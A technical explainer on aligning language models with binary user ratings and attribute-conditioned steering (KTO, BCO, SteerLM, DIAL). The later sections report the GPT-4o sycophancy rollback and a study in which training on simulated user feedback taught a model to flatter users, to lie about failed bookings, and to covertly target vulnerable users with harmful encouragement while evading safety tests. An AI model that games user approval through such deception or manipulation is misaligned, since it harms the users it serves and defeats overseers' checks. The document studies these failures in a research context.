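$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad ratings. Suppose a developer has 9,000 good ratings and 1,000 bad ones, and sets $\lambda_D$ to 1. The ratio is then $9/\lambda_U$, so $\lambda_U$ should be between 6 and 9. At 9, the two groups have equal total weight. At 6, the good ratings have one and a half times the total weight of the bad ones.

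The team found this range by experiment and attributes it to benchmark scoring, which usually rewards good answers more than it penalises bad ones. Where avoiding harm matters more, as in reducing toxic output, a ratio below 1 (here, $\lambda_U$ above 9) may work better.

The range is only a starting point. In the UltraFeedback test, which had equal numbers of good and bad answers, a ratio of 1 gave a BIG-Bench Hard score of 52.6, while 1.33, which is also within the range, gave 45.4 and 0.5 gave 30.5. Reweighting also magnifies errors in the smaller group. With $\lambda_U$ at 9, a mistaken thumbs-down has nine times the weight of a mistaken thumbs-up.

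### How BCO's reference point differs

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived a similar method (BCO) from DPO itself. They treat the policy as a classifier that predicts whether an answer is good, with the implicit reward as its score. For any reference point δ,

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \delta) \;-\; \log\sigma(\delta - \hat r_l)$$

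The left side is the DPO loss for a chosen and a rejected answer. The right side is an ordinary classification loss with a separate term for each answer, so it can be calculated from ratings of individual answers. It is always larger than the DPO loss, so reducing it also limits the DPO loss.

The DPO loss and the classification loss are closest when δ is midway between the two rewards. If the chosen answer has an implicit reward of 3 and the rejected one has 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. The classification loss is 1.36 when δ is 0 and 0.63 when δ is 2. Unpaired ratings have no such midpoint, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad answers, smoothed over recent batches.

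Unlike KTO's reference point, BCO's can be negative. Suppose training has made all the rated answers less likely, so that good ones have an average implicit reward of −1 and bad ones −5. BCO's reference point is then −3, so a typical good answer is already well above it. KTO's is at least zero, so the same answer is still below it and training continues to raise its probability.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that when ratings are unbalanced, BCO's midpoint drifts towards the larger group if the software averages the whole batch together. With nine good answers averaging 2 and one bad answer at −2, the pooled average is 1.6 instead of 0. Keeping a separate running average for each group and taking the midpoint of the two avoids this.

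BCO also corrects for good and bad ratings that come from different kinds of prompt. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up ratings will be for writing and most of its thumbs-down ratings for code. The model could then learn to associate the topic with the rating. BCO trains a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the rating was good, and multiplies the loss on each badly rated example by the predicted odds of a good rating. A bad rating on a coding prompt with a 20% chance of a good rating gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, while one on a writing prompt with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4.

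Jung and colleagues tested both corrections by converting UltraFeedback's scores for GPT-3.5's answers into binary ratings, counting only the top score of 5 as good. They trained the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 on these ratings and compared its answers with GPT-3.5's. The model trained with the plain classification loss won 12.2% of comparisons. Its win rate rose to 13.8% with the reference point alone, 14.8% with the prompt weights alone, and 16.2% with both.

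### Evidence on KTO and DPO

An early result from Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that pairs might be unnecessary. They ran a version of PPO on stored answers, with a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, a 30-billion-parameter Llama.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compared KTO with DPO on Pythia and Llama models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The data came from three public preference datasets, whose preference pairs were split into single ratings for KTO. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those in the dataset. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was about as good as DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning, KTO was better on the Llama models, where DPO produced long, rambling answers, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

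KTO might still have benefited from training on split pairs, since each good answer had a bad counterpart to the same prompt. To test this, the team randomly discarded up to 90% of the good answers before training Llama-7B. At 90%, ten bad answers remained for every good one, so they raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the complete pairs.

A second test trained Mistral-7B on only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Dropping the other answers removed 72% of the data.

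| Method | Win rate against the dataset's answers | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.0% | 56.3–63.7% |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2% | 61.6–68.8% |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% | 59.5–66.7% |

The test suggests that KTO can match DPO, or come close, with far less data and no pairs. The intervals overlap, so it doesn't show that KTO is better with one answer per prompt. Neither test fully reflects how a product collects ratings, because the team discarded answers at random, while users choose which answers to rate.

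The KTO paper suggests that DPO will do better than KTO when pairs are available and contain few errors or contradictions, since KTO may underfit by ignoring hard examples. KTO's tolerance of noise helps when raters make mistakes or disagree. The paper gives this as a likely explanation for KTO's good results on public datasets, which combine judgements from many people.

Later tests by other groups are less favourable to KTO. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did. It also failed to improve StableLM in two of three tests with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They suspect that KTO needs a stronger base model when good and bad ratings come from different prompts. But they used the same learning rate for every method, a fifth of the rate KTO's developers recommend, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage.

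In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared KTO and DPO on three coding models with 1.5 to 6.7 billion parameters. They used unit tests instead of human raters to label each program as good or bad. With these reliable labels, the choice between KTO and DPO made little difference. On the two hardest benchmarks, their scores were always within one percentage point of each other, and elsewhere KTO led by at most 2.4 points and DPO by at most 2.1.

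More detailed ratings produced a larger gain on the hard benchmarks. One bad rating for a whole program penalises its correct functions along with the faulty one, so Nechnech and colleagues also tested and rated each function separately. This raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on the harder part of BigCodeBench from 11.5% to 12.8%. A language model was a poor substitute for the tests, because its ratings matched the test results for 94% of failing functions but only 52% of working ones.

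Binary methods can do harm when examples labelled bad are not bad. Ma and colleagues trained models to write like a particular person, using that person's texts as good examples and other people's as bad ones. They scored the outputs by how closely the wording matched the person's own. On four of the five writing tasks, neither KTO nor BCO did better than fine-tuning on the good examples alone. On the fifth, writing abstracts, both did worse on one measure and better on the other. The other people's texts were often competent, so penalising them also penalised skills that everyone shared. When the team corrected the loss for this overlap, the method outperformed fine-tuning on every task. The same risk applies to any dataset that treats an answer as bad because nobody praised it.

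### What users' ratings record

The users who rate a product's answers are a self-selected sample. Suppose users are happy with 900 of 1,000 answers, but rate only 1% of the answers they are happy with and 10% of the rest. The developer receives nine good ratings and ten bad ones, although only a tenth of the answers disappointed users.

KTO's weights can rebalance positively and negatively rated answers, and BCO's prompt weights can adjust for topics that attract more complaints. Neither can recover the opinions of people who never rate anything. If those people prefer short answers and raters prefer long ones, training will favour long answers.

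A thumbs-up also reflects only what the user knew and felt at the time. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways in which ratings can reward harmful answers. Users may prefer to hear that they are right, rate advice before its consequences appear, or be unable to see what the model did on their behalf. A few may deliberately reward bad behaviour.

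### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of user ratings contributing to a failure in a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from users' ratings, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

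The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it acknowledges that they can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the effect of the weakened main reward signal. In some cases, memory also made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and the company did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so their share of the effect is unknown. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from the same week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

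OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. A model trained partly to earn good ratings was likely to do well on these measures whether or not its answers were better. A developer who trains on user ratings therefore needs at least one test whose score flattery cannot raise. OpenAI has since said it will include sycophancy tests in its release process and may block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trial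 results are good.

### Training against simulated users

Williams and colleagues had studied more extreme versions of the problem several months earlier. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and ran KTO repeatedly. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings became the next training set. Other language models played the users in four settings:

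| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a user's harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking travel | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, avoid the subject or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
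| Political questions | Sharing the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model rarely showed most of them. Preliminary runs with a different training method gave similar results, so the cause was probably the ratings and not KTO itself.

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers then made only some users vulnerable in this way. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Average ratings would not reveal this, because the harmed users were satisfied and everyone else received normal answers.

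Standard safety tests also often failed to detect the change. The trained models usually scored only slightly worse on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes better. Mixing safety data into the training improved those test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using a language model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left the trained model with subtler forms of manipulation.

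The experiments show that such targeting can happen, but not how common it would be in practice. The researchers acknowledge that their advice setting is unrealistic. They also wrote the vulnerable users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real conversations may contain fainter clues. On the other hand, real products can have far more users and rounds of training.

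### Ratings as a supporting signal

Meta gave user signals a smaller role in training its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, eight of which were released to the public from July 2024. The team trained classifiers to predict five reactions to an answer: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" emoji, written feedback, and continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

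In the end, Nie and colleagues used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only to help select answers for fine-tuning. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They consider how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning an open question.

Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement in week-long trials, but engagement was also the team's goal, so these results don't show that the answers were more accurate or better for users. Users may continue a conversation because they enjoyed an answer, or because it was wrong and they want to correct it.

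Real use also provides prompts, which can be valuable even without ratings. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a user trial, the copy trained on newer prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement and 1.6% higher on breadth.

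## Training on rated attributes and setting them at inference

A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer, but not whether the problem was a factual error, rudeness or length. Attribute scores rate these qualities separately. In attribute-conditioned training, the developer fine-tunes the policy on both good and bad answers, with each answer's scores in the prompt. At inference, the user can request the scores they want, or the application can do so for them.

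### The four steps of SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, presented the best-known version as a simpler alternative to RLHF, because every stage uses the ordinary next-token loss. They trained a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model in four steps:

1. **Train an attribute predictor.** The team took 48,800 conversations from Open Assistant, where volunteers had scored each answer on 13 attributes. They kept seven, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and converted the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9. A copy of the base model learned to read a prompt and an answer and write out the seven scores.
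2. **Label a larger set.** The predictor scored 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, which had no attribute scores. Its predictions also replaced the volunteers' scores on Open Assistant.
3. **Fine-tune on answers with their scores.** A second copy of the base model learned to write each answer after reading the prompt and the scores.
4. **Sample and retrain.** The team listed every combination of scores in the training data with a quality of 9 and had the new model answer prompts under those requests. The predictor scored the results, and the model trained on each answer with the scores it had actually received, which were not always the ones requested.

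The predictor and the policy see the same material in a different order. For the egg question, a record might look like this:

| Order | Attribute predictor | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How long should I boil an egg? | How long should I boil an egg? |
| 2 | Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one. | `quality:8,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:1,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0` |
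| 3 | `quality:8,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:1,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0` | Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one. |

Each model trains only on the last row. If $a$ stands for the scores, the policy's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, a, y_{<t})$$

Training on rated attributes is supervised fine-tuning with the ratings added to the prompt. A bad answer in the training data does no harm, because the model learns it as an example of what to write when the prompt specifies low scores.

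Dong and colleagues added the components one at a time and had GPT-4 score the model's answers to 80 questions. The table gives the total as a percentage of what ChatGPT 3.5 received:

| Training | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant answers without scores | 79.7% |
| With the volunteers' scores | 96.2% |
| Adding a focus on the 3,400 samples rated highest for quality | 98.1% |
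| With predicted scores in place of the volunteers' | 102.7% |
| Adding HH-RLHF and a small set about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| Adding the sample-and-retrain step | 104.2% |

Most of the gain came from including the scores. Without them, the model learns to imitate both good and bad answers, with nothing to indicate which kind the user wants. Predicted scores worked better than human ones, probably because volunteers differ in strictness and make mistakes, which a predictor partly averages out. The last step added little, so Wang and colleagues dropped it from their version in *HelpSteer*. They also replaced the predictor that writes scores as text with a regression model, which worked better. A 13-billion-parameter predictor was enough to label data for a 70-billion-parameter policy.

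Longer answers may explain some of SteerLM's gain. None of the seven attributes measured length, so a predictor that associated length with quality could teach the policy to write more when asked for high quality. SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, against 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. Twelve human judges also preferred SteerLM, though by a slightly smaller margin.

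### Moving the model towards the requested scores

Step 3 teaches the policy which answers tend to go with which scores, but nothing checks that its own answers meet a request. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *HelpSteer2*, adds such a correction. It begins with Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid a,x) = \frac{P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)}{P(a\mid x)}$$

$P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model gives answer $y$, and $P(a\mid x,y)$ is the predictor's estimate of the probability that this answer has the requested scores. Their product, rescaled to sum to one over all answers, is the distribution of a model that conditions perfectly on the requested scores.

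The formula matches the closed-form solution for the shared objective when the reference model is the fine-tuned model, the reward is $\log P(a\mid x,y)$, and β is 1.

The HelpSteer2 reward model outputs a single number for each attribute, so the team had to turn that number into probabilities. They centred a beta distribution (a curve over a fixed range) on the predicted score and took the area under it near each whole number. They set its width to match the spread in the training data. Under their settings, a predicted 3 out of 4 has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, so a requested score one point away can still have some probability.

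Sampling directly from the target distribution is impractical, so SteerLM 2.0 samples answers from the original SteerLM model, $Q'$, and weights them:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a\mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i\mid x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i\mid a,x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)}$$

$Q_\theta$ is the model in training. The weight $w_i$ is large if the target gives an answer a much higher probability than the original model did, and $b_i$ reflects how probable the answer already is under $Q_\theta$. Rescaling each set to sum to one gives $w'_i$ and $b'_i$, and the update changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to $w'_i - b'_i$.

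Suppose the request is for a helpfulness of 4 and the sample contains each egg answer once:

| Answer | Fine-tuned model | Chance of a 4 | Target | Original SteerLM model | $w'$ | $w' - b'$ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Until it is done" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| "Eight minutes" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.21 | −0.12 |
| "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.64 | +0.30 |

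The first update makes the third answer more likely and the other two less likely. Updates shrink as the model approaches the target, and reach zero when the two sets of weights agree. A developer can track progress by calculating the KL divergence between them.

According to NVIDIA's documentation for the method, *SteerLM 2.0*, each training record needs the prompt, the requested scores, several sampled answers, and three log-probabilities for each answer, from the predictor, the fine-tuned model and the original SteerLM model. All of these stay fixed during a round of training, so a developer can prepare them beforehand and keep only the model being trained in memory. The computation is still considerable, and the example command for a 70-billion-parameter model uses 256 GPUs.

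In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts and ran two rounds. The MT-Bench score rose from 8.17 with the original method to 8.28 with SteerLM 2.0, but scores on three other tests did not improve. The small rise is weak evidence because they also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoint to keep. They trained SteerLM 2.0 on one combination of attribute scores, the one they expected to produce the best answers, so their results don't show whether it follows a range of requested scores more accurately, which was the original reason for the correction.

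### How far the settings move the answers

A SteerLM model writes its answer to match the attribute scores in its prompt, so someone has to choose those scores at inference. By default, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0. An application can let users set some scores and fix the rest. Dong and colleagues recommend this for toxicity and violence, since a game might need an abusive character but a malicious user could request abusive text in other applications.

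To test the toxicity setting, they gave the model 100 prompts from a set that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They scored the answers with Perspective API, a classifier whose ratings run from 0 to 1:

| Requested toxicity | Average measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Measured toxicity rises at every step, but over half of the increase comes between 0 and 3, and text generated at the highest setting is still mild on average. A higher setting therefore produces more toxic text, but equal steps in the setting do not produce equal increases in toxicity.

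The humour test used only two prompts, and raising the setting changed the responses abruptly on one and gradually on the other. When asked for a joke, the model told one at a humour setting of 9 but replied that it didn't know any at 6 or lower. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a plain list of activities at low settings, added a quip at 6, and answered with a chat-up line at 9.

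In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues also tested verbosity and complexity. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity moved the reading level from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades. The second change looks small, but the reading-level formula measures only word and sentence length and may miss differences in content. In the paper's example, the simple explanation of gravity mentions tides and planets, while the complex one mentions the curvature of spacetime.

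Neither team measured whether changing one attribute altered the others, so a shorter answer may also have been less accurate. The teams also did not compare setting scores with giving a plain instruction such as "answer briefly", which needs no special training.

A different experiment in *HelpSteer* gives some evidence about separation. The team retrained the model several times, leaving out one attribute each time, and measured the quality that each attribute describes:

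| Attribute left out | Truthfulness (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower suggests coherence) | Reading level | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 0.575 | 3.07 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 0.538 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |

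Leaving out complexity lowered the reading level most, and leaving out verbosity shortened the answers most, so the model used those two labels as intended. The results for correctness and coherence are less clear. Leaving out correctness reduced truthfulness less than leaving out coherence, complexity or verbosity did. Leaving out coherence had a smaller effect than leaving out verbosity on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model.

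### Why HelpSteer2 asked for less

The default attribute values for the *HelpSteer* model were 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For the SteerLM models in *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues kept the first three at 4 but lowered complexity and verbosity to 2, because this produced better answers.

They attribute the change to the data. Answers averaged 497 characters in HelpSteer and 1,493 in HelpSteer2, but the average verbosity rating rose only from 1.5 to 2.0. A verbosity of 4 meant that an answer was long compared with others in the same dataset, so a 4 in HelpSteer2 described a longer answer than a 4 in HelpSteer.

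A requested score therefore has meaning only relative to the data behind it. A developer who replaces the training set or the predictor needs to choose the default settings again, and users' saved settings may produce different answers.

A higher score on these two attributes is also not always better, as it is for the other three. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is only 0.06, so requesting maximum verbosity adds text without making the answer more useful.

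### Qualities that move together

The model can learn to vary one attribute independently only if the training data contain answers that differ in that attribute and little else. The table shows how closely each attribute correlated with helpfulness in the two datasets. The last column, calculated from HelpSteer2's figures, gives how much each attribute typically varies among equally helpful answers, assuming a linear relationship with helpfulness.

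| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Remaining standard deviation, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.42 points |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 points |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.69 points |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.76 points |

With a correlation of 0.94, helpfulness accounts for 89% of the variation in correctness. Among equally helpful answers, correctness typically varies by less than half a point on a five-point scale, which is about the smallest difference raters can judge, so the data provide little information about how to change one attribute without the other.

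This matters mainly when helpfulness and correctness conflict, which is uncommon because hardly anyone wants a helpful answer that is wrong. For example, "nobody knows" may be fully correct but score poorly for helpfulness, and a model that has rarely seen that combination may invent a plausible answer instead. In *HelpSteer*, where the correlation was lower, removing the helpfulness label raised truthfulness from 0.561 to 0.575. This may reflect such a conflict, but the increase is small and comes from one run.

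The correlation grew stronger because better models wrote the HelpSteer2 answers. Nearly all the answers were coherent, so factual errors became the main reason to mark one down. The correlation is likely to grow further as models improve. A developer who wants independent control of each attribute has to collect unusual answers on purpose, such as correct but unhelpful ones. HelpSteer2 does this to a small extent by including some answers generated with randomly chosen SteerLM scores.

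Rare combinations of attribute values are a more general problem. Five attributes with five levels each allow 3,125 combinations, so HelpSteer2's 21,362 answers average about seven per combination, and they are unevenly spread. The original SteerLM had seven attributes with ten levels each, or ten million combinations, and about 400,000 conversations. A request for a combination that isn't in the data can still work if the model has learned each attribute's effect separately, but the training loss doesn't measure whether it has. SteerLM's fourth step avoids this risk by requesting only combinations that occur in the data, but a user who changes several settings at once may request one that doesn't.

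Errors in the predictor also pass into the labels. Suppose 10% of answers deserve a 4 for helpfulness, and the predictor gives a 4 to 90% of those and to 5% of the others. Then 9% of all answers are correctly labelled 4 and 4.5% are wrongly labelled 4. If a policy learned these labels perfectly and was asked for a 4, it would give an answer that doesn't deserve a 4 a third of the time. Random errors by individual raters may cancel out in the predictor, but a bias the raters share will not. Complexity was among the attributes HelpSteer2's raters agreed on least, so its labels are probably among the noisiest.

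### Whether requesting a high score avoids over-optimisation

PPO searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning does not search. It learns what answers labelled 4 look like and reproduces the share of mistakes in those labels. In the example above, a third of the answers do not deserve a 4, and longer training does not raise that share.

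Bayes' rule puts a limit on the drift. Dividing both sides by $P(y\mid x)$ gives

$$\frac{P(y\mid a,x)}{P(y\mid x)} = \frac{P(a\mid x,y)}{P(a\mid x)} \le \frac{1}{P(a\mid x)}$$

because no probability exceeds 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over the target's answers shows that its KL divergence from the fine-tuned model is at most $-\log P(a\mid x)$. If one in every hundred of that model's answers would receive the requested scores, no answer can become more than a hundred times as likely, and the divergence is at most 4.6 nats. In the egg example, 27.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers would receive a 4, so the limit is 1.29 nats, and the target's actual divergence is 0.49.

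The limit is looser for rarer requests. If the fine-tuned model would satisfy a request only once in a million answers, the limit is 13.8 nats, which leaves much more room for the predictor's errors to dominate. If the predictor wrongly gives high scores to a strange kind of answer, and almost no other answers meet the request, most of the target consists of strange answers. Requesting a high score therefore limits over-optimisation to what the model and data already contain, but does not remove it.

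SteerLM 2.0 keeps the bound over repeated rounds because it always takes $P(y\mid x)$ from the same fine-tuned model, so a second round moves the policy closer to the same target. Using the latest policy as each round's starting distribution could remove the bound, because $k$ rounds would multiply the original probabilities by $P(a\mid x,y)^k$, which is equivalent to reducing β to $1/k$. After four rounds, the third egg answer would have a probability of 97% instead of 58%, and the effect of the predictor's mistakes would grow in the same way.

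All of this describes the target, which a trained network may not match. The evidence is mixed. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted from the fine-tuned model and reached a very high perplexity, while DPO's stayed moderate. That version differed from NVIDIA's, which learns mainly from answers in existing datasets. In *HelpSteer*, the SteerLM model had a perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. But its answers were also twice as long, and longer text is often easier to predict, so the lower perplexity doesn't prove that the writing was better.

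Separate labels can help limit answer length, because a user can request high helpfulness and moderate verbosity together. With this request, answers from the *HelpSteer2* models averaged between 1,444 and 1,523 characters, close to the earlier fine-tuned model's 1,514. DPO and PPO did not lengthen answers much in the same experiments either, so the verbosity label may not be why length stayed stable.

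### Setting weights between rewards

A requested score names a level to reach. Several other methods let the user decide how much each of several rewards should count, which suits qualities where more is always better but one comes at the expense of another. With two rewards and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to one, the closed-form solution becomes

$$\pi_w(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y\mid x)^{w_1}\,\pi_2(y\mid x)^{w_2}$$

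where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the best policies for each reward alone. Suppose the egg answers have helpfulness rewards of 0, 1 and 2, as before, and brevity rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

| Answer | Helpfulness only | Equal weights | Brevity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Until it is done" | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| "Eight minutes" | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one" | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

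A developer could obtain the middle column by training a separate policy for equal weights, but could not train one for every weighting a user might choose. Merging weights approximates these policies with fewer training runs. The developer trains one model for each reward, then averages the models' parameters in the chosen proportions. The result can differ from the best policy because the formula requires combining probabilities, not parameters. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) objects to such user-specific combinations because a service has to switch between models as users' preferences change. Its method, directional preference alignment, trains a single model that takes the user's preference among the rewards as an input.

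Conditional language policies, which Kaiwen Wang and others introduced in 2024, also use one model. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), they feed the reward weights into the model's attention layers instead of writing them in the prompt. The same paper describes Panacea, which builds the weights into small trainable additions to the network. The paper adapts such mechanisms to control how strongly a model avoids risk.

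*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts several reward scores in the prompt and uses supervised fine-tuning, much as SteerLM does. At inference, a further calculation adjusts the scores to the user's preferences, aiming for a trade-off where no reward can be improved without lowering another. This partly solves the problem of rare combinations, since the user no longer has to guess which scores can occur together. The team reports using about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective reinforcement learning. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly specifies a score for each objective, and reports that its models could match different preferences among helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

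All these methods depend on a list of rewards that the developer fixed before training. A user who wants answers in the style of Shakespeare has no setting for that style unless the developer included a reward for it.

### Graded instructions without ratings

*DIAL* (2026) attaches the setting to a plain-text instruction. The user writes an instruction such as "Keep it short" and chooses how strongly the model should follow it. This is meant to save users from repeatedly rewording a prompt when the answer is too short or too long, because prompts alone don't reliably give such fine control.

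The method compares two predictions for the next token, one from the model with the instruction, $\pi_{\text{prompted}}$, and one without, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. It combines them at a level α:

$$\pi_\alpha \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{prompted}}^{\,\alpha}$$

This is the same kind of weighted combination as with two rewards, but α can exceed 1. Suppose the next token can either end the answer or continue it, and the chance of ending is 20% without the instruction and 60% with it. The combined chance of ending is 38% at α = 0.5, 60% at α = 1, and 90% at α = 2.

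Calculating this directly requires two passes through the model for every token. DIAL keeps the language model frozen and trains a small adapter to achieve the same effect in one pass. The adapter takes the instruction, the level and the model's internal state as input, and predicts a direction and a threshold. If the state's component in that direction is below the threshold, the adapter raises it to the threshold. Otherwise it leaves the state unchanged. During training, the adapted model generates its own answers at levels between 0.5 and 2, and the adapter learns to reproduce the combined prediction at each token.

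Training needs prompts and instructions but no rated answers. The dataset contains 98,625 instructions, covering personas, styles and checkable requirements such as a particular format. In tests on several model families, the measured strength of a style or persona increased with the level. The method improved results on checkable instructions when the prompt also contained the instruction, so the adapter supplements the prompt there rather than replacing it. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the adapter has 20.6 million parameters, and the model kept 96–99% of its normal throughput.

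The level is still relative, so raising it makes an answer shorter than the plain instruction would but doesn't set a number of words. Above a level of 2, the combined predictions lose coherence, a limit similar to the one on extreme requests in SteerLM. The adapter learns only from the model's own response to an instruction, so it cannot correct a misunderstanding or teach the model which answers people find better. It therefore complements preference training.

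### Control tokens and conditional pretraining

The simplest attribute has two values. Korbak and colleagues (2023) put a control token before each segment of training text to mark it as good or bad, and the developer supplies the good token at inference. According to the summary in *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the method reduced undesirable text with little loss of ability, even when users tried to provoke bad answers. The method works in pretraining, so the model learns what the labels mean from far more text than fine-tuning offers.

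Castillo and colleagues extend this to hundreds of labels and move them out of the prompt. They are concerned that a model normally receives instructions and ordinary text through the same channel. It has to infer from the text so far whether it is continuing, say, an encyclopedia or a forum, and a few forum-like sentences can change that inference. The surrounding text can weaken the effect of scores in a SteerLM prompt in the same way.

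Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, therefore has a separate encoder for labels. The text-generating network takes input from the encoder but cannot alter it. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into often interpretable features. The team filtered and grouped these features into 844 units, then marked each segment of training text with some units that were present and some that were absent. They also spliced documents together so that the preceding text poorly predicted what followed, which encouraged reliance on the labels.

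The model predicts the labels for its next segment itself unless a user steers it. A user can steer it by describing the desired behaviour in a sentence, which another component translates into units. The translation is approximate. On unseen behaviours, the similarity between the component's output and settings fitted from examples was 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match.

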